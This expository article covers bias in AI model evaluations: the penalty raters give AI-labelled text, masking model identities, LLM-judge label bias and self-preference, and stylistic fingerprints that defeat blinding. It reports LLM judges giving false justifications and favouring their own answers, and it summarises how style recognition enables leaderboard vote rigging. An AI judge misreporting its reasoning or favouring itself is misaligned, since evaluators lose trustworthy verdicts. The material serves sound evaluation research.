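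The most extensive evidence is on fiction and poetry. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans) reports 16 experiments. They had 27,491 participants, according to *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). Participants read a poem or story, usually by ChatGPT, and rated qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. Some believed a person had written it, and others believed an AI had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works.

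Raj and colleagues tried to remove the penalty by varying the narrator, the characters and the emotional tone, giving the AI a name and a gender, and having people read about AI's impressive abilities first. None of these changes reduced it reliably, and neither did calling the story a collaboration between a writer and an AI. The penalty also appeared with prize-winning stories by human authors, so weak AI prose can't explain it. The penalty was present on average, but some individual experiments found no significant penalty on one or more measures.

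The 6.2% is the gap between an AI label and a human label, so like Haverals and Martin's 13.7 points, it may overstate how much a true AI label lowers evaluations compared with no label. The data run from March 2023 to June 2024, and both the models and people's experience of them have changed a great deal since then.

### When an AI label hurts, helps or does nothing

The label seems to lower ratings most when readers care who is speaking. In the fiction experiments, perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of AI-written research summaries, cites a similar finding that employees accepted some AI help with messages but saw managers who used a lot of it as less sincere. Many readers think less of a story or a thank-you note if nobody meant it. That matters less for an answer about how to fix a program, which may be why Parshakov and colleagues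 found such a small shift.

One of Raj and colleagues' experiments, with 3,590 people, tested whether raters could set such feelings aside on request. Half were asked to judge a text as art and half to judge its objective qualities, such as coherence. The AI label lowered both groups' ratings by similar amounts. Telling raters to ignore the author is therefore a poor substitute for hiding who the author is.

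A criterion that raters can check for themselves may work better. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. When GPT-4's version was correctly labeled, 12 of 31 people chose it as the better match. When it was labeled as Queneau's, 6 of 33 did, so the more prestigious label did not make people more likely to choose a text that visibly broke the rule. With so few people, the drop could be chance.

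An AI label can also lower people's ratings without changing their behaviour. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labelled as human or AI work and let them pay, or do extra work, to finish reading it. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent as much time reading and were willing to pay and work as much as the others. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Labelled ratings may therefore mislead a company that wants to predict what customers will do, because they may partly reflect what people think they ought to prefer.

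Sometimes the label makes no detectable difference, as in Köbis and Mossink's poetry experiment. That result is compatible with a small effect, but it is a reason not to assume that every unblinded comparison has a large one.

In at least one experiment, participants did better with output labelled as AI-generated. In *LLM-Generated Tips Rival Expert-Created Tips in Helping Students Answer Quantum-Computing Questions*, Krupp, Bley and colleagues (2024) gave 46 students, most of them attending a winter school on quantum computing, four multiple-choice questions with a tip for each. Like Sun and colleagues, they varied the label independently of the true source. Students answered an average of 3.28 questions correctly when the tips were labelled as AI-generated and 2.48 when they were labelled as expert-written. The true source of the tips made no significant difference to the scores.

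The students' ratings of the tips did not differ significantly by label, so the label seems to have changed how they worked but not their opinions of the tips. Krupp and colleagues suggest that students read the supposed AI tips more critically because they knew that AI makes mistakes, or that AI help made the questions seem easier. Sun and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation by tracking their participants' eyes. People looked at the text of an answer more often when it had an AI label, and at the label more often when it said a human was the author. Krupp and colleagues' four groups had between 9 and 15 students each, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the difference.

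If the effect is real, participants' expectations affected their results even on an objectively scored multiple-choice test, which matters for evaluations that measure what people achieve with an AI's help.

The effect of a label in an evaluation also depends on who is rating. *LLM or Human?* cites a finding by Li and colleagues that disclosing AI use lowered ratings on average and made them more varied, because some readers rated much more harshly and others did not change their ratings.

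### The names of particular models

All of these experiments contrasted AI with a human. This label effect matters when a company compares its assistant with human experts. It matters less when comparing two models, because raters who dislike AI will mark both down. The risk there is that raters favor one model's name over the other's. None of the experiments above gave human raters the same text under the names of two different models, so their results can't show how much a famous name affects ratings.

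A team can measure this for its own raters by collecting answers from both models and showing each pair to one group with the true names, to another with the names swapped, and to a third with no names. The analysis is the same as Haverals and Martin's. The main obstacle is the number of ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 1,570 independent choices in each group. Detecting a shift of 7.5 points, like the one that true labels caused in Haverals and Martin's experiment, would take about 700 per group. Several choices from one rater provide less information than the same number from different raters, so the real requirement is higher.

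For most teams it is cheaper to hide the names than to find out what they are worth.

### How to mask the outputs

Masking begins once the outputs are stored and nobody can swap a bad one for a better one. The steps below assume a pairwise comparison but need little change for single ratings.

1. **Put every output into the same template.** Copy the text into one plain layout with one font. Logos, links to a company's help pages, file names and browser tab titles can all give the source away. So can the page's underlying code, if it includes a field with the model's name that a curious rater could open.

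2. **Remove self-identification.** Models sometimes state their own name or their maker's. A script can search every output for a list of model, product and company names. Someone who will not be rating should then look for indirect references, such as a mention of the maker's usage policies. Make the smallest edit that works and apply the same rule to every system.

3. **Use neutral names.** "A" and "B", or "left" and "right", carry no information about the source. "Baseline" and "candidate" tell the rater which one the team hopes will win. Tie the letter to the position on the screen, never to a model.

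4. **Draw a fresh random order for every item and every rater.** A new order each time keeps the letters from tracking a model, and it also deals with habits of choosing by position.

5. **Give the key to someone else.** The outside colleague who codes the data in Born's procedure can hold it, and should neither rate nor talk to the raters.

The second step needs the most judgement. Suppose an assistant called Larkspur begins an answer with "As Larkspur, I can't see your order, but you can return the kettle within 30 days." Deleting the first two words leaves a natural sentence. But if a user asks which company made the assistant, an honest answer consists of the information the team has to hide. It is better to exclude such prompts from the blind comparison for all systems, under a rule written before anyone sees the ratings, and to assess them separately.

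Editing also changes the outputs being tested, so the team should count its edits for each model. If it edits 60 of one model's 200 answers and two of the other's, clumsy edits could lower the first model's score. A model's habit of announcing its name may annoy users, and a masked comparison won't measure that effect. Haverals and Martin removed only obvious leftovers, such as an opening line that introduced the rewritten version.

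Randomising which model's answer appears on the left matters even if no rater ever recognises a model. If two models are equally good but raters pick the left-hand answer 54% of the time, a model that is always on the left will appear to win 54% of comparisons. If each model is on the left half the time, the habit helps both equally, so the expected result is 50%. Strict alternation would also balance the positions, but a rater who noticed the pattern could work out the whole sequence from one recognised answer.

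Software usually generates the random order from a starting number called a seed, and recording the seed lets others reproduce the order. But anyone with the seed and the script can also reconstruct the key, so the seed should stay with the key until the evaluation ends. For a small team, an encrypted file is enough if only the key holder has the password. Staff who answer raters' questions then can't accidentally reveal who produced an output.

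Raters may need to know that some or all of the texts come from AI, for example because a consent form has to mention it. This doesn't break masking as long as the statement applies equally to every output. Questions about which model wrote which text should wait until the rater has finished judging. None of these steps disguises a model's habitual phrasing and formatting, which can reveal its identity even after all names are removed.

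### Whether LLM judges avoid the problem

An *LLM judge* is a language model that a team uses in place of a human rater. Labels identifying who produced an output can affect its ratings, even though it has no career or commercial interest in the result and the team can control exactly what it reads.

Haverals and Martin gave their literary comparisons to 13 language models as well as to people. The models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time when blind, 29.8% with true labels, and 64.1% with reversed labels. The label effect, which is the difference between the two labeled conditions, was 34.3 points. This was about two and a half times the effect in people, and all 13 models showed it. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's writing against Queneau's, and the effect was 25.8 points.

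The reasons these judges gave also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien vocabulary in Queneau's science fiction passage when it was labeled as his, and called the same words excessive when it was labeled as an AI's. In the exercise without the letter "e", the labels shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's. The models chose GPT-4's rule-breaking version in 11 of 38 runs under its true label and in 23 of 36 under a human one. One judge justified its choice by claiming that the passage successfully left out the letter. A fluent explanation from an LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that the label did not influence the verdict.

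Later models show the effect too. Sun and colleagues gave their health answers to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all eight gave higher trust ratings on average to answers labeled as human. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn this preference from human writing and from the human ratings used in training, but neither experiment tested this.

Researchers have also varied the model names shown to LLM judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts and then judge all 30 under true, false and missing labels. The name "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" to lower them. Claude picked its own posts as the best 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when its posts were labeled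 as Gemini's. Scores for qualities such as coherence and informativeness changed much less, by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ten topics are too few to show how these names affect judgments in general, and the three models date from 2024 and 2025.

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) ran a much larger experiment and found that model names had smaller effects. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, each under ten attributions. Agreement was generally high whichever model was named as the author, and three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements attributed to them. The author's nationality could have a much larger effect. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% agreement when the author was "a person" and 0% when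 the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle, so the label had changed the standard it applied.

Leaving labels out of the judge's prompt removes all of these effects, but not *self-preference*, the tendency of an LLM judge to favour text that the same model wrote.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on 620 questions from practising doctors. Eight models from four companies each answered every question. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one, in an order reshuffled for every judge and question. A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others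 ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it first, the self-preference is three positions.

On average, the models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight did so, by between 0.32 positions for a Qwen model and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also ranked them highly, so its self-preference was only 0.97 positions. Another Qwen model ranked its own answers above just 30.2% of competitors, yet still placed them 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

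Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with every model's name showing. Self-preference was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible, so hiding the names did not reduce it. Showing them may have made the judges slightly more careful. The judges were also instructed not to work out which model had written an answer. Their preference probably comes from familiar wording or from shared ideas about what a good answer contains.

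A judge can favour an answer that shares its ideas without being biased. If a model recommends an uncommon but correct treatment as the doctor and then rewards it as the judge, the seven judges that rank that answer lower are wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not completed the blinded physician review that could separate such cases from favouritism. But a team that uses one of the two models it is comparing as the judge can't tell correct judgements from favouritism.

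The simplest precaution is to keep a model from judging any comparison that includes its own answers. Other models from the same company should be excluded too, since judges placed answers from their own company's two models 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. For instance, a team comparing a GPT model with a Claude model could use judges from Google and Qwen. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several companies. A panel can't correct a preference that all its judges share, and in these rankings an answer twice as long tended to place 1.31 positions higher.

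## Style that gives the model away, and testing whether the blind held

Hiding a model's name blinds only the raters who can't recognise its writing. A model may open with "Certainly!", answer every question in bulleted lists, or refuse medical requests in the same apologetic sentence, and someone who uses it daily may recognise it without a label. The test then counts as blind although the rater can tell which model wrote the answer, the same problem von Osten had when his horse could see despite the undersized blinders.

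### What gives a model away

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested how accurately a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into categories, could tell which model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models of 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained the classifier on most of the answers and had it identify which model wrote each of the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only two models to choose between, it was right at least 97.2% of the time.

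They then removed cues to see which mattered. When they replaced every word with "xxx", leaving only the bold type, headings, lists and other formatting, a classifier still identified the model 73.1% of the time. When they instead removed the formatting and punctuation and shuffled the words into random order, accuracy was 88.9%, so word choice alone identifies most answers. The distinguishing words are often ordinary. ChatGPT often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude often began by referring back to the prompt ("based on the text") and used "the" and "and" less often than the others. Given only the first word or word fragment of an answer, a classifier was right about 50% of the time.

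Related models are harder to tell apart. When a classifier had to identify which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 wrote a response, its accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. Blinding may therefore be easier for a company comparing two versions of its own assistant than for one comparing its assistant with a rival's. The company can't count on this if training changed a lot between versions, since a classifier could distinguish a Qwen model's responses before and after instruction training 96.8% of the time.

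The length of an answer can also help identify the model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell one model's answers from those of 21 others, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For seven well-known models answering ordinary English prompts, classifiers using only the answer's length were 63% to 78% accurate, and those using how often each word appeared were 92% to 96% accurate. Accuracy was highest for prompts in some other languages and for specialised prompts, including mathematics, code and requests for harmful help. The models probably differed in whether and how they refused the harmful requests.

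Today's language models can do this without a purpose-built classifier. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that they can often name the author of a single text, and that they agree on what sets each company's models apart. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that Claude's stories return to the same motifs and end quietly, and Gemini 4 Argon noted that Gemini's stories give invented people common default names. So removing names from the prompt doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge is blind. The same two models also misattributed 88% and 93% of the texts by Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to Claude. A judge or rater who makes that mistake may score a text higher because of another model's reputation.

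### How Arena keeps its voters blind

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has depended on blind voting since its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Visitors write their own prompts, and the site picks two models at random. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), visitors can continue the conversation with the same two models before voting, and they see the models' names as soon as they vote. Under the rules in Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the rankings, so votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the models by name don't count.

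An answer can still reveal which model wrote it. As a safeguard, Chatbot Arena voids the vote when this happens, according to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a stronger filter, introduced in July 2025, which uses a language model to find conversations where the visitor tried to learn a model's identity, for example by asking "What is your name?" It flagged under 4% of votes. In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed.

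These filters catch a stated identity but not a voter who recognises a model's style. Arena's design may help voters learn to do so, because it shows them the names of both models after every vote. The conversation can then continue with a new pair of models. In data from April to July 2025, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation. The other 30% or so came from people who had seen the names of at least two models minutes earlier. Nobody seems to have tested whether regular voters learn to recognise models this way. The reveal also helps attract volunteers, so Arena could lose votes by removing it. A team that pays its raters has no such reason to show them the names before the study ends.

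The blind is also weaker when a battle starts partway through a chat with a model that the visitor chose by name. Since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since May those votes have counted towards the rankings. Arena found that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier answers. Voters might prefer a style they had chosen and grown used to, but models may also do better when they continue a chat begun by a related model. LMArena had already found that Gemini models lost more often later in a conversation, and that the drop was smaller when the preceding answer came from another Gemini model. Arena now estimates the same-company advantage and subtracts it for text and several other categories, which removes the average effect whatever its cause.

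Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that companies test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Voters can't have encountered such a model elsewhere, though they may recognise its family. If the company then releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A change in the score after release could mean that voters have learned to recognise the model, but it could equally be due to a change in prompts or a lucky early score.

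Huang and colleagues studied recognition because a dishonest voter could use it to favour one model. In their simulations, about a thousand such votes could alter the leaderboard. The defences they proposed or helped to introduce include logins, limits on votes per account, tests to exclude bots, less weight for repeated prompts, and statistical checks for unusual voting patterns. Arena told them it knew of no attempt at manipulation. In 2025 it tightened its limits on repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and began discarding votes from people with unusual voting patterns.

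These measures all target dishonest voters, so they will miss an honest visitor who half-recognises a favourite model and judges its answers a little more generously.

### What human raters recognise

Huang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each prompt on dozens of answers to it, whereas an Arena voter usually sees only one answer from each model to a new prompt. The classifiers' accuracy of above 95% therefore shows that the text contains information that identifies the model, but not that people use it.

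Most people can't tell whether a machine wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time, and another study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish human writing from that of any of six language models.

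A few people do much better than these averages. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), researchers hired people to read non-fiction articles, decide whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explain why. According to *Beyond Detection* (2026), the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on one article out of 300. They relied on typical AI vocabulary and on qualities such as formality and originality. People who rarely used language models did poorly but reported high confidence.

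Practice seems to help mainly when people find out whether they were right. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one human and one AI-written, and concluded that people can learn to tell them apart when they get immediate feedback. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), however, describes earlier research in which more exposure to the mix of human and AI writing online did not improve detection. Arena reveals which models wrote the responses after each vote, so voting there is more like the Czech experiment than like browsing the web.

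All of this research is about telling human text from machine text. Most AI evaluations compare two models, so a rater would have to tell one machine from another to break the blind. That might be harder, since both texts share the general marks of AI writing, or easier for someone who has used both products for a year. It therefore helps to find out who the raters are. A member of the public with no interest in chatbots is probably blind once the model names are removed. A professional annotator who works with several models every day may not be, and the developer's own staff are the worst choice because they have read thousands of their model's answers.

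### Disguising the style

A team can ask the models for similar-looking answers or rewrite the answers afterwards. Sun, Yin and colleagues tested both approaches, retraining the classifier on the altered answers each time. They tried two instructions on four smaller open models and two kinds of rewriting on the five chat models.

| Change to the answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | What raters can no longer judge |
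|---|---|---|---|
| Models told to use plain text only | 96.3% | 91.4% | Whether the layout helps the reader |
| Models told to write one paragraph of at most 100 words | 96.3% | 93.0% | Depth and completeness |
| Another model paraphrases each answer | 97.8% | 91.4% | Wording and tone |
| Another model summarises each answer | 97.8% | 58.1% | Most of the answer |

Only summarising had much effect, but it leaves little of the original to rate. Human raters may be easier to fool. Someone who recognises a model by its bold headings loses that cue once the headings are removed, and is unlikely to notice how often the model writes "the".

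*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) gives another reason to think so. Armstrong trained a classifier on original passages about financial risk by seven models, and it identified which model wrote new passages 98.7% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after another model paraphrased the passages, and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings, when guessing would give about 14%. Yet a classifier trained on rewritten examples scored over 99% on the same kinds of rewriting, so the paraphrases still contained the clues, but in a form missing from the first classifier's training data. Neither experiment tested people, but raters who know a model from everyday use have also learned from its original prose, so paraphrasing might blind them better than the 91.4% in the table suggests.

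Disguising the models' styles also changes what the team is measuring. If one assistant lays out a recipe in numbered steps and the other writes it as a paragraph, stripping the formatting removes a real advantage. A word limit penalises an assistant whose strength is thoroughness. An instruction to be brief also means the team is testing the models under a prompt that customers may never use, as in the anonymous developer's comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Paraphrasing carries the greatest risk because the paraphrasing model can correct or introduce mistakes, and raters end up judging its prose instead of the original.

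How much style to remove depends on what raters are judging. If they are checking whether legal advice is correct, wording and layout matter little, and putting every answer in the same plain format loses almost nothing. If they are choosing which assistant is more pleasant to talk to, style is much of what they are judging, so the team should leave it alone and accept an imperfect blind. Paraphrasing works best as a second test on a sample of the pairs. If the new assistant's lead survives, it probably wasn't caused by raters recognizing the assistant's phrasing. If the lead disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the paraphrase may have removed either the phrasing that identified the assistant or the quality that raters preferred.

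When answers appear live, a model's speed can help raters identify it, and raters may also prefer the faster model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts its scores for loading time. Showing stored answers all at once is an easy way to avoid the problem.

### Adjusting the scores for style

The alternative is to leave the answers alone and correct for style in the analysis, which Arena has done in some form since 2024. Its rankings use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β, and estimates the strengths from the votes. The probability that model A beats model B is

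1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

Two equally strong models each win half the time. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz)),

where z is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and γ is the weight that voters give to length, also estimated from the votes. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens (words or word fragments) count for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (z = 0.02) and for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 (z = 0.33).

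If γ is 1 and two equally strong models write answers of 300 and 100 tokens, then z is 0.5 and the longer answer wins about 62% of the time. Without the extra term, the calculation would rate the first model as stronger because of that 62%.

Length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

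Li and colleagues point out that the votes are observational, so the apparent effect of length may be due to something else. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer and better than a bare answer, and adjusting for length could take away credit the model deserves. The right adjustment also varies by task. When Arena launched a leaderboard for search in August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently there, and it turned the adjustment off by default while it investigated.

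Style adjustment also doesn't repair the blind. It estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and similarly formatted. If a voter recognises Claude by its opening sentence and favours it, the length and formatting terms can't explain the extra wins, so the calculation counts them as strength. Adding more style terms won't solve this, because features detailed enough to identify every model would leave nothing for β to measure.

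### Asking raters to guess

A team can't disguise style completely, so it should check whether raters could tell which model wrote which answer. The simplest way is to ask them, after they finish all their ratings, which model they think wrote each of a few answers. They should be able to reply "don't know", and if they do guess, they should say how sure they are and what they based the guess on.

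A *blinding index* is a number computed from these guesses that shows how far the blind held. A common one, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, applies to one arm of a study at a time:

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all replies, including "don't know".

It is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses incorrectly, and 0 if the right and wrong guesses balance.

Suppose 200 raters each judge one pair of answers from a company's new and old assistants, then guess which answer came from the new one. If 110 are correct, 50 are incorrect and 40 say they don't know, the index is (110 − 50)/200 = 0.30. With 200 independent raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.42, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The result is consistent with 60 raters recognising the new assistant, 100 guessing and being right half the time, and 40 declining to guess.

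A pairwise comparison has only one arm in this sense, because every pair contains both assistants. If raters score single answers instead, the team needs a separate index for each assistant. Suppose that, for each assistant, raters guess "new" 110 times, "old" 50 times and "don't know" 40 times. The index is then 0.30 for the new assistant and −0.30 for the old one. The raters haven't recognised either assistant and just prefer to say "new", but a team that calculated only the new assistant's index would miss this.

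Raters' confidence helps to interpret their guesses only when considered alongside accuracy, because raters can be overconfident, as the novices in the detection study were. If the raters who said they were certain were nearly always right, they probably recognised the style.

### From the index to a bound on the bias

The index measures recognition, and a team mostly wants to know how far recognition could have moved the result. A rough estimate for a pairwise comparison needs three assumptions:

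- Believing that an answer comes from the new assistant raises a rater's chance of voting for it by *s* percentage points.
- The belief has the same effect whether it is right or wrong.
- Raters who answered "don't know" had no belief that affected their vote.

Right guesses then raise the new assistant's win rate and wrong guesses lower it, so the net bias is the index multiplied by *s*. If guessing the source sways raters no more than seeing a label would, the effect of a true label is an upper limit for *s*. True labels moved votes by 7.5 points in Haverals and Martin's experiment and by up to 16 in Zhu and colleagues'. With an index of 0.30, the corresponding upper limits on the bias are about 2 and 5 points.

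If the new assistant won 60% of the comparisons, it would still be ahead after subtracting a 5-point bias, ignoring sampling error. If it won 53%, the bias could explain its whole lead.

Both figures are for human and AI labels, so a careful team would measure *s* for the two assistants' own names. Even that may be too low for raters who recognise an assistant, because they are likely to be its regular users and may like it more than the average rater does. We can get a pessimistic bound by assuming that raters who would otherwise have split evenly vote entirely by their belief about the source. Then *s* is 50 points and the bias is 15 points, and few published differences between leading models are larger than that.

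### When the guess comes from the quality

Raters can guess the source correctly without recognising a model's style. Suppose they know that one assistant is newer and assume that newer means better. If the new assistant is better and wins 130 of 200 comparisons, and every rater guesses that the winning answer came from it, then 130 guesses are right and 70 are wrong. The index is again 0.30, but no vote is biased, because each rater chose the better answer first and inferred the source from that choice.

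Medical researchers have disagreed for years about whether to test if a blind held. Patients who get better tend to conclude that they received the real drug, so if the drug works, they will tend to guess correctly even if the blind held. Monaghan and colleagues report that guesses at the end of a trial can't be reliably separated from hunches about whether the treatment works. For such reasons, the 2010 edition of the CONSORT guideline stopped asking researchers to test whether blinding had succeeded. Others still want it tested, since analyses of trials in leading journals suggest that blinding may succeed less than half the time. Both sides broadly agree that the important problem is bias caused by beliefs about who received what, whether or not those beliefs come from a broken blind.

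One reply to the objection is to ask patients early which treatment they think they received. A patient who guesses on the first day, before the drug can have worked, must be relying on something else, such as the taste of the tablet. AI evaluations have no such delay, because a rater sees the quality of an answer while reading it. The closest equivalent is to recruit separate raters from the same pool, show them only the opening line of each answer, and ask them which model wrote it. An opening such as "Certainly! Here's a simple guide" can give away the model before the rater has seen whether the guide is any good. Separate raters are necessary because the question would make the main group think about authorship.

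The votes also help show how raters guessed. In the case with 110 correct guesses, suppose that raters preferred the old assistant's answer in 80 of the 200 pairs. If they had assumed that the answer they preferred came from the new assistant, they would have guessed wrong in all 80. If they guessed correctly in 50 of them, they must have used some other cue, and their stated reasons may identify it. "It always uses that kind of table" suggests recognition, while "it got the date right" suggests an inference from quality. A low number of correct guesses among the 80 wouldn't show that the blind held, however, because pairs in which raters recognised and favoured the new assistant would mostly be among the other 120.

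Even raters who correctly recognize a model's answers may not rate them differently. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) asked users and therapists to rate answers written by human therapists and by language models, and to say which was which. They identified the source well above chance, but those who could tell the difference did not give significantly different ratings from those who couldn't. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

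A high index is therefore a reason to look for bias, but a team that finds one shouldn't throw out every rater who guessed correctly. In the example where all the raters inferred the source from the quality, that rule would delete the 130 comparisons that the new assistant won and keep the 70 that it lost, turning a 65% win rate into zero. It is safer to keep all the votes, publish the index and the bound with the result, and repeat the comparison with raters who don't know either assistant.

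## Expectations when the rater also uses the model

In many evaluations, people use the model for a while and then rate it. Their expectations can affect the model's answers as well as the rating, because people who think a model is weak may prompt it differently from people who think it is brilliant. Someone who has heard that a model is poor might write longer, more careful requests, get better answers as a result, and still give it a low rating. When raters read stored answers instead, their expectations can affect only the rating.

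### The same models under different descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models: a bottom, middle and top tier model from both OpenAI's GPT family and Anthropic's Claude family. The GPT models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, in that order. A web page gave the model's name, its release year and scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page often described a different model from the same family, so a person using GPT-3.5 might read that they were using GPT-5.

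The researchers paired every real tier with every described tier and assigned nine people to each pairing in each family.

| Real model | Described as bottom tier | Described as middle tier | Described as top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle tier | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Top tier | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

People then used the model for three tasks: making an image that resembled a target, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Before and after the tasks, they rated how useful and easy to use the model was, from 1 to 5, and how intelligent it seemed, from 1 to 7.

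Before use, average ratings for usefulness and ease were 4.21 in the oversold group and 3.96 in the undersold group, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations. Average ratings for perceived intelligence were 5.46 and 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. Most of this second gap came from underselling. The undersold group rated intelligence 0.53 standard deviations lower than the matched group did, while the oversold group rated it 0.12 higher.

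According to one sentence in the paper's description of the procedure, participants completed the first questionnaire before seeing the web page. If so, the page could not have caused these gaps. But in the rest of the paper, the ratings come after the page, and chance alone would rarely produce an intelligence gap that large (p = 0.0009), so the sentence is probably a mistake.

After the tasks, the undersold group raised their ratings and the oversold group lowered theirs. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close. This is their most important claim, but their evidence for it is thin, because their tables give each group's average ratings only before use and they report no significance test for the remaining gap.

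Among people with equally good models, ratings fell further when the description had been grander. But this would also happen if the description no longer affected their final ratings. For example, if someone given a grander description starts at 6, someone given a plainer one starts at 4, and both finish at 5, their ratings have moved in opposite directions but ended up equal.

Two-thirds of the oversold group had a bottom-tier model, and two-thirds of the undersold group had a top-tier one. If final ratings had depended only on the models, the undersold group should have finished higher. Any lead the oversold group still had in the final ratings would therefore understate the effect of the description. The clearest test would compare final ratings among people who had the same real model but read different descriptions.

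The groups also prompted differently, mainly on the task with the initials. The oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, and its messages were shorter and closer together. The undersold group's messages more often built on the model's previous answer, for example by asking it to keep an animal theme but make it funnier. The oversold group's final phrases were about twice as similar to the model's wording (0.32 against 0.17, where 1 means identical). On the other tasks, the differences in prompting were weak or inconsistent. The task with the initials was the most open-ended, but it also always came last, so the effect may depend on the type of task or may grow over a session.

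Morabito and colleagues compared these habits by group without adjusting for which model each person actually used. Most people in the oversold group had a bottom-tier model, so they may have sent a string of short demands because its jokes were bad, regardless of what they had expected.

The analysis of output quality did adjust for the real model. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, and the scores rose with the model's real tier (p = 0.0006) but did not differ significantly by description (p = 0.28). The second result is imprecise, since the published coefficients imply that, with equally good models, the oversold group's work could have been from about 0.2 standard deviations worse than the undersold group's to 0.75 better. GPT-5 was also one of the six models, so self-preference may have widened the gap between the tiers.

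People's changes of opinion about the model had little to do with the quality of their work. They were related to whether the model had met expectations and how much confidence people had gained in working with it. The link with expectations is partly built in, since saying that a model exceeded your expectations is close to saying that your opinion of it rose. The quality scores were also noisy enough that they could easily hide a modest link between quality and opinion. They correlated at only about 0.30 with the average scores of three human raters, and the raters agreed with one another no better.

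### Whether leaderboards measure expectations

Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the data behind public leaderboards, measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Their experiment doesn't support this for leaderboards built on anonymous votes. Each participant used one model, believed they knew its name, and filled in a questionnaire about it. A voter on Arena compares two answers without seeing the models' names, so a general belief that AI is wonderful or overrated favours neither answer.

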